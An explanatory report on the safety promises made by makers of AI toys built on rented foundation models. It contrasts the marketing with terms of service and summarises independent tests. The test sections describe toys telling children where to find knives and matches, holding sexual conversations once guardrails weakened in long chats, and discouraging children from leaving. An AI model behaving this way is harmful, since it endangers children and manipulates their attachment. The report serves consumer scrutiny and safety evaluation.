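# What safety guarantees companies can honestly make about products built on third-party AI models

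## How a product is built on another company's model

A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model that other products run on. Few companies can afford to train a good one, so most businesses that sell an AI product rent access to another company's model. The provider, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, trains the model and supplies access to it. The deployer builds a product on the model and sells it to the public. The deployer's product sends text or speech to the model and gets replies through a paid connection called an API (application programming interface). Many companion chatbots, designed to act as a friend, partner or confidant over time, work this way. So do most AI toys, which hold open-ended conversations with children using a generative model, one that composes new sentences instead of playing stored ones.

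A company that sells an AI toy puts its name on the box and answers parents' questions, but another company runs the software that generates what the toy says. In *The dangers of AI-powered toys*, the consumer law specialist Christine Riefa told Stokel-Walker that toy manufacturers may have very little control over the models in their toys. The degree of control varies between parts of the product. A company can vouch for the parts it runs itself, but it needs some other basis for promises about the parts it only configures or takes on trust, and it may not have one.

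### One question, step by step

Suppose a five-year-old asks a toy bear what makes a match burn.

The microphone and the small computer behind it are the deployer's part of the product. Curio, a Silicon Valley company that makes plush AI toys, has published a description of its hardware. A "Voice Box" inside the toy starts listening when someone shakes it or presses its button, and stops when someone switches it off or after ten minutes without activity. It encrypts the audio and sends it over the home Wi-Fi to Curio's servers. Curio can change the box's behaviour after the sale through firmware updates (new versions of its built-in software).

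Next, a speech-recognition program turns the sound into text. The deployer can run its own program or buy the service from another company. Kidscient's *Privacy Policy* (2026), which covers a learning app for children, names Microsoft's Azure Speech as the service that transcribes the child's voice. The technology chief of the speech company ToyTalk told Communications of the ACM in 2015 that children are hard to transcribe because their voices are higher, they stutter and repeat themselves, and they use different words. A mistake at this step carries through to the end, even if every later step works correctly. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a toy-safety survey by the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, found that the robot Miko 3 sometimes registered "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the name of a shooting game, and then talked about the game.

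The text now reaches the deployer's server, which assembles a request for the model. The request starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the deployer sends with every conversation. In the bear's system prompt, the deployer might tell the model to speak as a cheerful friend of small children and to refer questions about fire to a grown-up. The server then adds the conversation so far, because a model usually keeps nothing from one request to the next. The research toy in *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) sends the 12 most recent messages (six exchanges) and a running summary of everything earlier, written by a language model. The deployer chooses all of this. It can also let customers add instructions. Curio's app has a menu where parents can see which model the toy is using and add their own prompts, for instance to bring up dinosaurs more often.

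A content filter, a separate program that checks text and can block it, may screen what goes into the model, what comes out, or both. (Filters and system prompts are both guardrails, meaning measures intended to keep a model's replies within set limits.) A deployer can write its own filter or switch on the provider's. Google's *Safety settings*, the developer page for its Gemini models, lists five categories of filter that a deployer can adjust, including sexually explicit and dangerous content. These filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, so a toy maker that doesn't change the settings ships a toy without them. The deployer cannot adjust Gemini's built-in protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children. When one of Google's filters blocks something, the API returns an error code and no text, so the bear will say nothing unless the toy maker has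 prepared a stock reply.

The question about the match reaches the model only now, on the provider's computers. The deployer chooses the model and may be able to request a particular version, one fixed state of the model, and stay on it until the provider retires it. The provider can change everything else at this step, including whether to answer at all. NPR's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reported that in November 2025 OpenAI suspended FoloToy, the Singapore-based maker of a talking teddy bear called Kumma, for breaking OpenAI's usage policy, the rules on what customers may do with its models.

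The reply comes back to the deployer's server as text, and a text-to-speech program, often supplied by yet another company, reads it aloud. The *Privacy Policy* of one children's chat app lists Google's Gemini API as the source of the replies and ElevenLabs, a voice company, as the source of the speech. A talking toy bear can therefore depend on three outside suppliers, one each for speech recognition, text generation and speech synthesis, and any of them can change its service after the bear is made.

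All this assumes the reply exists as text before anyone hears it, which depends on the design. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* describes three designs. The chained design runs the steps one after another, as above, and the deployer's software can hold a reply back until it has passed a check. A speech-to-speech model takes in and produces audio directly, and OpenAI recommends it for conversations that should feel immediate and let the user interrupt. The third, GPT-Live, listens and speaks at the same time and hands the reasoning to a second model in the background, which may come from a different provider.

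A toy maker that uses the chained design can truthfully tell parents that every reply goes through its filter before the child hears it. To make the same promise with either of the other designs, it would have to hold back the audio and check it first, losing the speed that led it to choose that design.

### The doll with 8,000 lines

Talking toys that depend on a distant server are older than generative models. Mattel's Hello Barbie went on sale in November 2015 at about $75, and from the outside it worked much like today's toys. The child held down the belt buckle, a microphone in the necklace picked up the question, and the audio went over Wi-Fi to the servers of ToyTalk, an outside company. Unlike the models behind today's toys, ToyTalk's software chose from replies its staff had already written and recorded, as the company's chief executive, Oren Jacob, explained in DW's *Barbie's digital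 makeover sparks concerns* (2015).

Vlahos (2015) watched Barbie's writers at work for *Barbie Wants to Get to Know Your Child*. For each of the doll's questions, they listed the words a child might answer with. When the doll asked "how are you?", "good", "fine" or "fantastic" led to the same cheerful line, and "bad" led to a sympathetic one. The writers prepared for nearly 200 answers to a question about favourite music. When the speech recogniser failed or a child gave an unforeseen answer, the doll played an all-purpose fallback such as "Really? No way!" The writers also drafted safe replies on God, bullying and looks. In all, the doll had 8,000 lines. Anyone could read them beforehand in a document of more than 260 pages, which Reese (2015) linked to in *Wi-Fi-enabled 'Hello Barbie' records conversations with kids*.

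Mattel could therefore promise that, short of a break-in to the system, the doll would never say a sentence outside those pages. It could not promise that each line would suit the moment, since a misheard word might trigger a cheerful reply to a sad remark. If a line turned out badly, Mattel could delete it. In 1992 an earlier doll, Teen Talk Barbie, caused an uproar with a line about math class being tough, and Mattel deleted the line from the chip, as Vlahos recounts.

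Like its successors, Hello Barbie relied on another company's service, and a careful script could not protect Mattel's customers if that service shut down. The dolls' conversation features stopped working on July 15, 2019, when ToyTalk, by then called PullString, shut down the service, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

### Why nobody can read a generative toy's lines in advance

A generative model writes its reply one token at a time, each a word or a piece of one, rather than choosing from a list of lines. At every step the model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. The software adds that token to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text as input. After "A match burns because", the next token might be "the" four times in ten and "it" twice in ten. Once two runs draw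 different tokens, they continue from different text, so the same question can get very different answers. Murray and colleagues saw this in their tests of three toys, and they present their transcripts as a sample of what the toys produced.

Some APIs let the deployer turn the randomness down with a setting called temperature. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

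*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*)

As *T* falls towards zero, the highest-scoring token takes nearly all the probability, and an identical input will nearly always produce an identical reply. But inputs are rarely identical, because each includes the system prompt, the earlier conversation and the transcript of what the child just said, hesitations included. If a second child talks about dragons for ten minutes and then asks why matches catch fire, the model receives a new input. A low temperature therefore makes replies more repeatable, but it doesn't let anyone read all the possible replies in advance.

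Such a list would be impossibly long. A short spoken reply might run to 40 tokens. If just ten tokens were plausible at each step, a single input would have 10<sup>40</sup> possible replies, compared with the 8,000 lines that Hello Barbie's writers had to check. Nearly all the possible replies would be harmless variations on one another, but no person or program can check every one to certify that it is harmless.

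A toy maker that learns of a bad reply has no scripted line to delete. It can reword the system prompt, tighten a filter or change models. Each change makes such replies rarer, but only testing can show by how much. In a chained design, however, a plain word list will reliably stop the listed words from reaching the loudspeaker, though the model may convey the same idea in other words. A company could also offer Mattel's old guarantee by having the model only pick from a written script, but then it would no longer be selling open-ended conversation.

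### What the deployer controls

The system prompt is the part of the chain most easily mistaken for control over the model. The deployer writes it and can truthfully tell parents what it contains, but whether the model still follows it forty minutes into a conversation depends on the model. The table sorts the parts of the chain by whether the deployer controls them, for a deployer that rents its model through an API.

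| Part of the product | The deployer decides | It can only request | It cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing and speaking | When the microphone is live; which speech services to buy; the voice | Correct transcription of a child's speech | How a bought-in recogniser learned to transcribe |
| Instructions | The system prompt; how much earlier conversation to send | That the model follow them | Why a particular reply departed from them |
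| Filters | Its own filters; the provider's adjustable settings | Any change to the provider's built-in protections | How the provider's own filters work inside, and what they miss |
| The model | Which provider and which model, from those on offer | Continued access; time on a fixed version; notice of changes | The training data; internal changes to the model or the service around it |

### Longer chains

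Real products often involve more companies than the table shows, the simplest addition being a shop. Murray and colleagues bought a small plastic robot, Robot MINI, from an online retailer called Little Learners. It was marketed as using ChatGPT, but it could not hold an internet connection long enough for them to test it. A reseller like this cannot influence the prompt, the filters or the choice of model unless the maker lets it. But it controls its own listing, so it can test samples, demand documents from the maker and stop selling the product.

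In white-label manufacture, one company makes a generic talking device, perhaps complete with app, server and model account, and another sells it under its own brand. The brand makes the promises, but the manufacturer writes the system prompt. The brand may not know which provider supplies the model, and buyers know even less. *AI Teddy Bears*, a forum post, describes a bear its writer bought for $70 from a company called EBLOMA, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o with no subscription. The post offers three guesses about who was paying for the model, one of which involves spyware.

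Even established toy companies can be vague about whose model is inside. Curio describes its model as built specifically for its toys, yet Murray and colleagues found that its fine print lists OpenAI and Perplexity AI among the companies that may receive a child's information. Miko has said that it uses its own conversational model and does not rely on general ones such as ChatGPT, according to NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*. But its website listed "GPT" for a sister product, the Miko Mini, and a Google case study implied that Gemini helped supply the guardrails. These statements may all be true, because "our model" can mean one the company trained from scratch, one it adapted, or a rented model with a long system prompt. The company's control over the model differs greatly among the three.

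FoloToy's Kumma used GPT-4o by default, but owners could switch to other models through a web page. An owner who switched would have learned very little from any safety test the company had run on the default.

A deployer can also run a model without using a provider's servers. Some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. *If My Toy Could Talk* describes a toy system whose makers host Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, on their own equipment. Hobbyists can also run such models at home. *The Easy Way to Build Interactive AI Toys for Your Kids* presents a kit that pairs a small circuit board inside the toy with an Apple computer that runs the model, and notes that the model will not update without the owner's knowledge.

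A company that hosts its own copy of a model can freeze it for the life of the toy, and no provider can alter that copy or cut off access to it. But the company also loses any checks the provider was running. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI runs classifiers (programs that sort content by type) over its API traffic to catch uses that harm minors. A self-hosting toy maker has to supply such checks itself or go without. It usually can't see the training data either, because a model's parameters can be published without the data. And the model still samples its replies token by token, so the company has no script to read.

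It can be hard to tell from outside whether a product runs on a self-hosted model or a rented one. The software that serves Llama in *If My Toy Could Talk* accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's API, so a deployer can swap one for the other with little change to the toy. After its suspension, FoloToy kept advertising OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while OpenAI said the company's access was still revoked. A parent who has the bear cannot tell which of the possible explanations Landymore lists is correct: a false claim, a new account under another name, or one of OpenAI's own open-weight models.

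## What companies promise parents and users

Sellers of AI toys ask parents to trust them about which model a toy uses, and they also promise safe conversation, better learning and friendship, often on the same page. In a March 12 letter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising in the United States, Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand cited companies advertising AI toys as "a safe, gentle friend", as a source of "academic tutoring" and as a way to enable "daily love" (U.S. Senate, 2026). The senators called the toy makers' claims largely unsubstantiated and urged the FTC to investigate. They wrote that a quick search for "AI toys" on Amazon returned more than 2,000 results, priced from under $10 to $999. Amazon has since removed AI toys for children from its US and Canadian sites, and eBay is removing them worldwide, according to *Breaking News*, a statement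 from the children's advocacy group Fairplay (Verghese, 2026).

### Promises about every conversation

The boldest claims are outcome promises, which state that something will never or always happen. Miko, which sells small wheeled robots for children aged 5 to 10, makes several. In June 2026 Miko's *Safety, Privacy & Responsible AI* page promised "No unsafe conversations. No surprises." In January Miko had used its home page to promise conversations that were age-appropriate "every single time", and in May Miko offered "Guaranteed safety & privacy" in its listing for the $199 Miko 3. Contixo advertised a plush cat, the AI Pixie-Paw, as providing "storytelling, learning & safe roleplay" to children as young as three, according to Tangermann (2026), in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*. (Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to stop selling it online after NBC News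 tested it.)

Promises like these are true only if every reply the toy gives is suitable, whatever the child says and however long the conversation lasts. The deployer doesn't control that, because the model composes the replies and nobody can read them all beforehand. The promises also cover models the toy doesn't use yet. Pendley (2026), in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday*, warns that a bear bought in November may change by February.

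A company that promises its toy will never give an unsuitable reply would break that promise even if the toy were very good. Suppose that only one reply in 100,000 is unsuitable, and that 10,000 children each hear 50 replies a day. The toys would give 500,000 replies a day, about five of them unsuitable.

Curio makes a milder promise. In July 2026 it described its software as built for "G-rated AI interactions", borrowing the American film rating for general audiences. Raters give a film a G after watching the finished version, but nobody can review a conversation before it happens. Curio can truthfully tell parents that it aims for G-rated conversations. Miko makes a similarly modest claim further down its safety page, in answer to a question about whether children can get inappropriate responses. It says its safety system "is engineered specifically to prevent this", which describes a design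 goal and, unlike the headline on the same page, allows for the possibility of failure.

Companies promise benefits in equally sweeping terms. FoloToy's shop front offers to turn "every 'why' into a learning moment". Miko's home page says its robots improve problem-solving, social skills and even physical development. To know that a toy improves problem-solving, someone would have to compare children who use it with similar children who don't. A company can pay for that study but can't control the result, and a later change of model might make the result out of date. The senators wrote that there was little information on how AI products affect children's learning and social development.

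### Numbers, and words that sound like numbers

A measured claim states how often something happened in a specified test. A toy maker might write that reviewers judged 12 of 5,000 replies unsuitable when they tested a named model version in October 2026. The company would need to have run that test and counted honestly, and it controls both. It would also need to say which version it tested, since the figure may not hold for the next version.

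Miko came close to a measured claim in December 2026. Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, quotes its statement: "In our internal child-safety benchmarks, Miko outperforms leading general-purpose AI models." The statement doesn't specify the rival models, the questions or the margin. The comparison is also easy to win. The senators pointed out that OpenAI itself describes ChatGPT as not meant for children under 13, so a robot could beat it on a child-safety test and still give a five-year-old many unsuitable answers.

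In *Do AI Toys Ever Make Mistakes?*, Curio separates simple mistakes, such as a misheard word or a wrong fact about dinosaurs, from critical ones, which involve inappropriate or dangerous information. It tells parents that critical mistakes "rarely, if ever, happen", but gives no count. Curio may be able to estimate a rate by reviewing a sample of children's conversation transcripts, which it keeps for 90 days, partly for what it calls "safety verification".

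### Switches, routines and refunds

Companies can more easily support feature claims, which state that the product has a certain part or setting. Miko advertises that parents can disable the camera or microphone "with one tap". Curio tells parents that its toys listen only after someone turns them on. For these claims to be true, the switch has to exist and work on every unit, which the deployer can and must check before shipping. Giella reports that one toy in a 2026 test took photographs even though the testers had switched on a setting meant to prevent it.

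A company can also promise an outcome while describing a feature. Miko's safety page lists four layers of protection: an age-filtered model, "harm blockers", replacement of unsafe responses, and continuous safety testing. It gives all four the same description, "Blocks adult, violent, suggestive, or sensitive topics." Miko can prove the feature claim that it has a filter, but saying that the filter blocks those topics is a promise about results. The description also makes no sense for the fourth layer, because testing doesn't block anything.

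Claims about testing are process claims, which describe what the company does. Miko also lists third-party AI safety evaluations, security audits and reviews of whether the robot suits children's stage of development. These claims are true if the work took place, which Miko can know but parents can't, because the page names no evaluator and gives no results. A company can honestly use absolute wording about its own actions. "We never sell personal data" is as sweeping as "No unsafe conversations", but Miko can keep that promise by not selling any. A promise to retest after every model change is harder to keep, since the company has to find out that the model has changed.

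A remedy promise commits the company to doing something if the product fails. Miko offers a 30-day money-back guarantee and a one-year warranty on the Miko 3, and Curio accepts returns within 30 days of delivery. Companies can keep such promises whatever the model does, provided they stay in business. But the existing ones were written for hardware. In the leaflet for its smaller robot, the Miko Mini, Miko (2023) limits the warranty to manufacturing defects, decides for itself what counts as a defect, and offers repair or replacement. If the robot says something frightening in its eighth month, the refund period is over and the warranty probably doesn't apply. A toy maker could promise a refund for that too, because it could keep the promise without predicting what the model will say.

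Promises about the service can be as hard to keep as promises about replies. Curio assures buyers that free chat "will always be available" for its toys, but that depends on Curio surviving and its suppliers continuing to serve it. Hello Barbie's owners could no longer talk with their dolls after less than four years. Other companies have overstated availability from the start. Common Sense Media (2026) found that some toys promoted as always-available companions had a seller-imposed limit of 30 hours of free use a month.

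### Promises made without saying them

Buyers also infer claims that a company never states. Advertising specialists call these implied claims. BBB National Programs runs the US advertising industry's self-regulation for children. Its *Generative AI Risk Matrix* (2025) prompts companies to check their ads for performance claims "express or implied". It also lists as a risk an ad that helps a child form a one-sided emotional bond with a chatbot.

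Parents, for example, have long read a "3+" age label as a statement about choking, because American rules ban small parts in toys for children under three. On a talking toy, they may reasonably take it to mean that the conversation also suits a three-year-old. The seller chooses the label, but it would need tests of the toy's replies to very young children to support that second meaning.

Some sellers give conflicting ages for the same toy. On November 23, 2026, a coalition of more than 155 groups and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay about AI toys, more than 50 of which had recently been on sale on Amazon in the US. Many listings had "for kids 3+" in the title but an age setting of 16 to 18, according to *Amazon, eBay AI Toy Sales Must Stop, Says Global Coalition* (Verghese, 2026). A parent would see the title first. The announcement doesn't explain the mismatch, but some sellers may have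 been careless, and others may have wanted to avoid the checks that apply to children's products. The coalition also found a plush bunny, listed for ages three and up, that connected to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

A toy's shape influences children as well as parents. A teddy bear, or a rabbit like Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, looks like something made for a small child to confide in. Curio describes a 2026 University of Washington study in which children aged 6 to 11 met three of its plush toys. The children treated the toys as social beings, asking their names, birthdays and favourite colours. A company that puts a model in a plush toy is therefore inviting trust, and has to make sure the toy's replies are trustworthy.

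A well-known AI company's name on a toy does not prove that the company approved the toy or that the toy shares ChatGPT's safeguards, although it can suggest either. FoloToy has advertised a plush toy as "Powered By GPT", and Miko uses almost the same words in its app listing, although it has said elsewhere that it relies on its own conversational model. Landymore reports that the US PIRG Education Fund found at least five toys that claimed to use Google's Gemini, even though Google says that developers may not use it in products for minors. If those claims were true, using Gemini in the toys broke Google's rule.

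Parents can also read too much into safety seals. Miko and Curio both display a seal from kidSAFE, a private certification programme. In a December 2025 press release, Miko (2025) said the seal confirms that its robots are "safe and privacy-compliant". According to the release, kidSAFE tests for compliance with the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the US law on collecting data from children under 13. A robot could comply fully with that law and still tell a child where to find matches. kidSAFE is more cautious on its *Official Membership Page* for another talking robot, stating that the product meets "certain standards of online safety and/or privacy". In early 2026, a U.S. Senate letter asked Miko what testing kidSAFE had done on its devices.

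### What the terms of service take back

FoloToy's *Terms of Service* (2025) took effect on November 20, 2025, the same month OpenAI suspended the company. The terms differ sharply from FoloToy's sales pages, and Miko's rules for a children's story contest differ from Miko's safety page in much the same way.

| Company | In the advertising | In the terms |
|---|---|---|
| FoloToy | Kumma is the "perfect friend for both kids and adults" | People under 18 "may not register or use the Services" |
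| FoloToy | "Built for Curious Kids. Designed for Thoughtful Parents." | No guarantee that the AI's output is accurate or appropriate |
| Miko | "No unsafe conversations. No surprises." | AI-generated stories may include "inappropriate material" |

FoloToy makes toys for children, but its terms, read literally, forbid children to use them. A later clause begins "If your child uses the Services" and makes the parent responsible for supervision. The terms also make parents responsible for whatever the AI generates in response to their child. FoloToy classes output shaped by prompts or settings as "third-party content" and accepts no responsibility for it, although it sells the toy and chooses the default model.

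Miko's disclaimer is narrower, since it covers only stories made with Miko's own story-making app and entered in the contest. But the contest was for children aged 5 to 10, the age group its robot is meant for, and parents had to accept that the app might produce unsuitable stories and that Miko would not be liable for them.

Companion apps carry similar warnings, even though their appeal lies in giving users someone to confide in. Character.AI, whose users chat with invented personalities, warns that replies may be inaccurate or offensive and that people use them at their own risk, according to ConductAtlas' *AI-Generated Content Disclaimer*. HakkoAI, which offers text and voice calls with AI characters, says it does not promise that everything the characters send is "completely trustworthy".

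The terms usually describe a generative model's behavior more accurately than the advertising does. They also make it hard for a company to claim it was surprised by unsuitable replies, because they show it knew the product could produce them when it advertised the product as safe. *When an AI Teddy Bear Crosses the Line*, by advertising lawyers at the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, predicts that regulators will compare the word "safe" with what the model actually does.

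### The companies' case

Toy makers can fairly reply that parents want plain language. Few people would read an error rate on a box, and most know that a "safe" car can still crash. Many AI toys also have protections that ordinary chatbots lack. Murray and colleagues, quoted by FlowingData (2025), found it "obvious" that some companies had made their toys behave more suitably for children than adult chatbots do, though the protections varied and sometimes failed. Common Sense Media found guardrails on sensitive topics in every product it tested, but judged 27% of the toys' outputs inappropriate for children. When a reporter asked Curio's Grem about a contentious political slogan, the toy called it "a bit complicated" and suggested talking about a favourite story or game, according to The New York Times' *They’re stuffed animals, they’re also AI chatbots*.

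These safeguards are a good reason to let companies describe what they have built, but they don't justify the word "guaranteed". Companies can write plainly for parents without it. Curio's article on mistakes, for example, tells parents that "No AI system is perfect", explains what can go wrong, and suggests that they read the conversations in its app and report strange replies. Yet in its FAQ, Curio also tells customers that it is "guaranteeing peace of mind for parents". To a parent comparing two listings, a company that drops such phrases may look less safe than a competitor that keeps them.

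## What independent tests of AI toys found

Few parents can test a toy before they buy it, but outside groups have begun to. The US PIRG Education Fund (PIRG) surveys toy safety every year, and its campaign director, R.J. Cross, told Giella that the November 2025 survey was the first to include AI toys. PIRG tested more AI toys that December and in November 2026, and other groups ran their own tests. The testers talked to the toys as a buyer could and recorded the replies. These tests showed that some promises were false, but they rarely showed which part of the product had failed.

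### Three toys in November 2025

For PIRG's first test, Murray and colleagues bought four toys and got three working well enough to test fully: Kumma, the Miko 3, and Grok, a $99 plush rocket that Curio sells for ages 3 to 12. (The rocket is unrelated to the AI model Grok.) They examined what each toy would talk about, how it kept a child playing, how it handled privacy, and what controls it gave parents. For the content tests, they asked about dangerous household objects and raised sex, drugs and violence, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. They set the child's age to five on Grok and the Miko 3; Kumma had no age setting.

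| What the testers tried | Grok (Curio) | Miko 3 (Miko) | Kumma (FoloToy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about dangerous household objects | Refused most questions, but said where to look for plastic bags | Refused most questions, but said where to look for plastic bags and matches | Said where to look for knives, pills, matches and plastic bags |
| Short questions on adult topics | Often said it wasn't sure and changed the subject | Usually suggested asking a grown-up | Gave some information, then tried to change the subject |
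| Long conversations on adult topics | Kept clear limits on some topics, such as weapons | Remembered too little to hold one | Discussed sexually explicit topics at length |
| Saying goodbye | Sometimes objected | Sometimes objected | Said it would be there when the tester came back |

All three toys seemed fairly safe when testers asked only short questions about adult topics. Even Kumma, when asked what cocaine was, called it harmful and suggested talking about something fun. The longer conversations were much worse. In one, a researcher chatted with Kumma about the cartoon *Peppa Pig* and innocent things to do on a date, then introduced a sexual term. Kumma explained it in detail and asked a follow-up question. In other conversations, some lasting up to an hour, Kumma raised sexual scenarios that the researcher hadn't mentioned. Murray and colleagues thought a child was unlikely to ask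 the same questions, but they were surprised at how readily Kumma introduced new explicit ideas.

Grok did much better, but its answers still broke a promise by Curio. The company's app told parents that its toys "don't discuss adult themes, violence, politics or other sensitive subjects". Grok refused to give a pretend Norse warrior any weapons, but it readily talked about the glory of dying in battle. It also answered questions about God and the Bible, carefully and without taking sides. Many parents wouldn't mind any of this, but Curio had made an outcome promise about whole subjects, so the Norse conversation alone broke it.

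Some claims about parental controls also failed, although a company can check these features more easily than every reply its model might give. Miko advertised that parents with a paid subscription could limit screen time. The testers paid, set a limit of 30 minutes a day with a break reminder every 15 minutes, and found that the robot carried on past the limit without any reminders. The setting applied only to the children's section of the phone app. Miko's weekly report to parents also showed 19 minutes of use in a week when the testers had used the robot for more than an hour. FoloToy advertised a dashboard where parents could monitor their child's experience, but the testers found that it gave parents no information about how a child used the bear.

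Other troubling replies would get past an ordinary content filter that blocks sex, drugs and violence. When a tester asked the Miko 3 how it would feel if the tester left, the toy said it "would feel very sad". When a tester wanted to go and play with friends, it started a nursery-rhyme video. Murray and colleagues couldn't tell whether Miko intended the video to keep children playing. In *Your Kid's AI Friend Was Delisted, Not Recalled*, Brinsa describes a plush toy that told a security researcher to speak with a grown-up. When he replied that he had nobody like that, the toy offered its own friendship. Before a company promises "no unsafe conversations", it has to decide whether conversations like these count as unsafe.

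A refusal can also go wrong. According to TechRadar's *AI teddy bears spark fresh 'Funzo' fears*, one malfunctioning toy tells children "I can't help with killing you". This sounds like a garbled stock refusal, in which case a safeguard meant to protect the child produced the frightening sentence.

### Which model gave which answer

Murray and colleagues tested Kumma with more than one model. Under the default, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the bear told them where to look for dangerous objects and held the sexual conversations. They switched it to Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral AI, before the exchange in which it explained step by step how to light a match. (It also said that matches were for grown-ups.)

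Later accounts often combine these failures. PIRG's president, Park (2026), wrote in a letter to supporters that "one teddy bear" had described sexually explicit content and given instructions for lighting a match. The bear did both, but a reader who knows that Kumma came with GPT-4o could easily blame OpenAI's model for both. Murray and colleagues printed no answer from GPT-4o to the match-lighting question, so their report doesn't show whether the model would have done better.

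The distinction matters to a toy maker that hopes to fix a problem by changing suppliers. Models from two different companies gave unsuitable answers through the same bear, which suggests that FoloToy's own safeguards were weak at the time. Murray and colleagues noted that FoloToy, unlike some competitors, did not claim on its website to have built robust guardrails.

Curio's rocket, Grok, is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Curio's fine print suggests that Grok may have used an OpenAI model too, yet it refused most of the questions that Kumma answered. The testers couldn't establish which model Grok was running, and Curio may use OpenAI for only part of the work. OpenAI told the testers that it gives its customers some tools for detecting harmful content, but they couldn't find out whether the toy makers were using those tools.

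If the toy maker's own safeguards account for much of the difference, a company can't defend a safety promise by naming a reputable model or blame the model for every failure.

### After the first ten minutes

Kumma's worst replies came late in long conversations. OpenAI had already acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. Murray and colleagues add that guardrails are especially likely to fail when the user approaches a forbidden topic gradually.

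Part of the explanation is probably that the model receives the earlier conversation with each new question. If the system prompt is 300 words long and each exchange adds 100, the instructions are nearly all of the model's input at the first question. After 60 exchanges, they are 300 words out of 6,300, or less than 5%. The rest is conversation, including the toy's own replies. If those replies have already become slightly more adult, another small step in that direction fits the pattern, even though the model might have refused the same request at the start.

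The Miko 3 avoided this because it remembered too little for a tester to lead it gradually from one topic to another. When a researcher told it his favorite color was blue and immediately asked what his favorite color was, it couldn't answer. (In a separate chat mode, it could remember such things for a few prompts.) But Miko's website said the robot was "built to be your new best friend", which is hard to reconcile with forgetting what a child says. A longer memory would help the robot fit that description, but it would also make Miko's promise of safe conversation harder to keep.

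The pattern appeared again a year later, when PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its November 2026 survey. Two had safety filters that became less reliable as conversations continued, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). Brinsa writes that the safeguards broke down in conversations lasting 20 to 30 minutes. A child could easily talk to a new toy for that long.

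A company that has tested its toy only with single questions therefore has evidence about how the toy responds at the start of a conversation, but very little about how it responds later. The company could honestly report the result if it said that it tested only single questions. Parents who read that a toy is "safe" will assume that it stays safe throughout a half-hour conversation.

### More than a quarter of replies

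Most of the published tests give examples of bad replies without saying how often they occurred. An exception is the work of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, whose testers judged 27% of the outputs inappropriate. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covered Curio's Grem, a toy called Bondu, and the Miko 3, and rated the overall risk of AI toys "Unacceptable". According to the nonprofit's announcement (Common Sense Media, 2026), the inappropriate outputs included mentions of self-harm, drugs and risky behavior. The announcement advised parents not to give AI toys to children aged five or under and to use extreme caution up to age 12.

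That sounds far worse than PIRG's results for Curio and Miko, whose toys had refused most of the dangerous questions. The two findings are compatible, because a failure rate depends on what the testers ask and what they count as a failure. For example, a toy that gave bad replies to half of all probing questions and to no ordinary ones would fail 27% of the time in a test where 54% of the questions were probing. If a child asked only one probing question in a thousand, the same toy would give that child a bad reply about once in 2,000 questions.

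The announcement doesn't give the number of replies the testers collected or the share of their questions that were meant to provoke unsuitable replies. So the 27% shows that the guardrails on these toys often failed under test, but it doesn't measure how often a child would hear something unsuitable. "Mentions" of drugs could also include both warnings and invitations, and a toy maker that wanted to dispute the figure would need to see how the testers had scored each.

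Common Sense Media based its verdict on content and on three other objections: the toys create emotional attachment by design, collect extensive data in children's private spaces, and often misunderstand or misinform the child. A toy maker could cut the 27% to almost nothing and still have a product that Common Sense Media considers wrong for a four-year-old.

### The cat, the panda and the bunny

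By November 2026, toy makers had had a year to respond to PIRG's first test. NBC News bought the AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat that Contixo advertised for "safe roleplay" from age three. Tangermann reports that the cat gave testers graphic descriptions of massacres and sexual violence from real wars.

The replies he quotes read like entries in a reference book. An adult who asked a general-purpose chatbot about the same events would probably want that kind of answer, but it was wrong for the cat, a product for three-year-olds. A more accurate model wouldn't have prevented this. The toy has to tailor its replies to a small child throughout the conversation.

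It is less clear how hard the testers had to push. In his first article, Tangermann wrote that the cat was "eagerly describing" atrocities. Two weeks later, in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*, Tangermann (2026) wrote that testers "easily coaxed" it into doing so. A toy that brings up a massacre during a bedtime story is more worrying than one that answers a direct question about it, but a company could not honestly label either one "safe roleplay".

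NBC's testers also found toys that switched from English to Mandarin without warning, and others that struggled to spell "apple". These failures matter because many of the toys are marketed as helping children learn. A company that advertises reading practice needs to test spelling as well as safety.

The seven toys PIRG tested included a stuffed panda from GoLabs and Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, which Alilo markets for children as young as three. Daily Voice reports that both toys gave sexually explicit answers. The panda also listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match, and the bunny told researchers where to find bleach, batteries, knives and plastic bags. In another November report, a toy yeti from Ebloma would direct young children to batteries and plastic bags, according to *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026).

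The questions about household objects deserve more attention than the sexual conversations that made the headlines. A three-year-old is unlikely to know the words that prompted Kumma's sexual responses in 2025, but small children often ask where things are, and one could ask about plastic bags without any prompting. These questions are also harder to filter, because the words are harmless and an adult who asked would want a helpful answer.

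### One repair that worked and one that didn't

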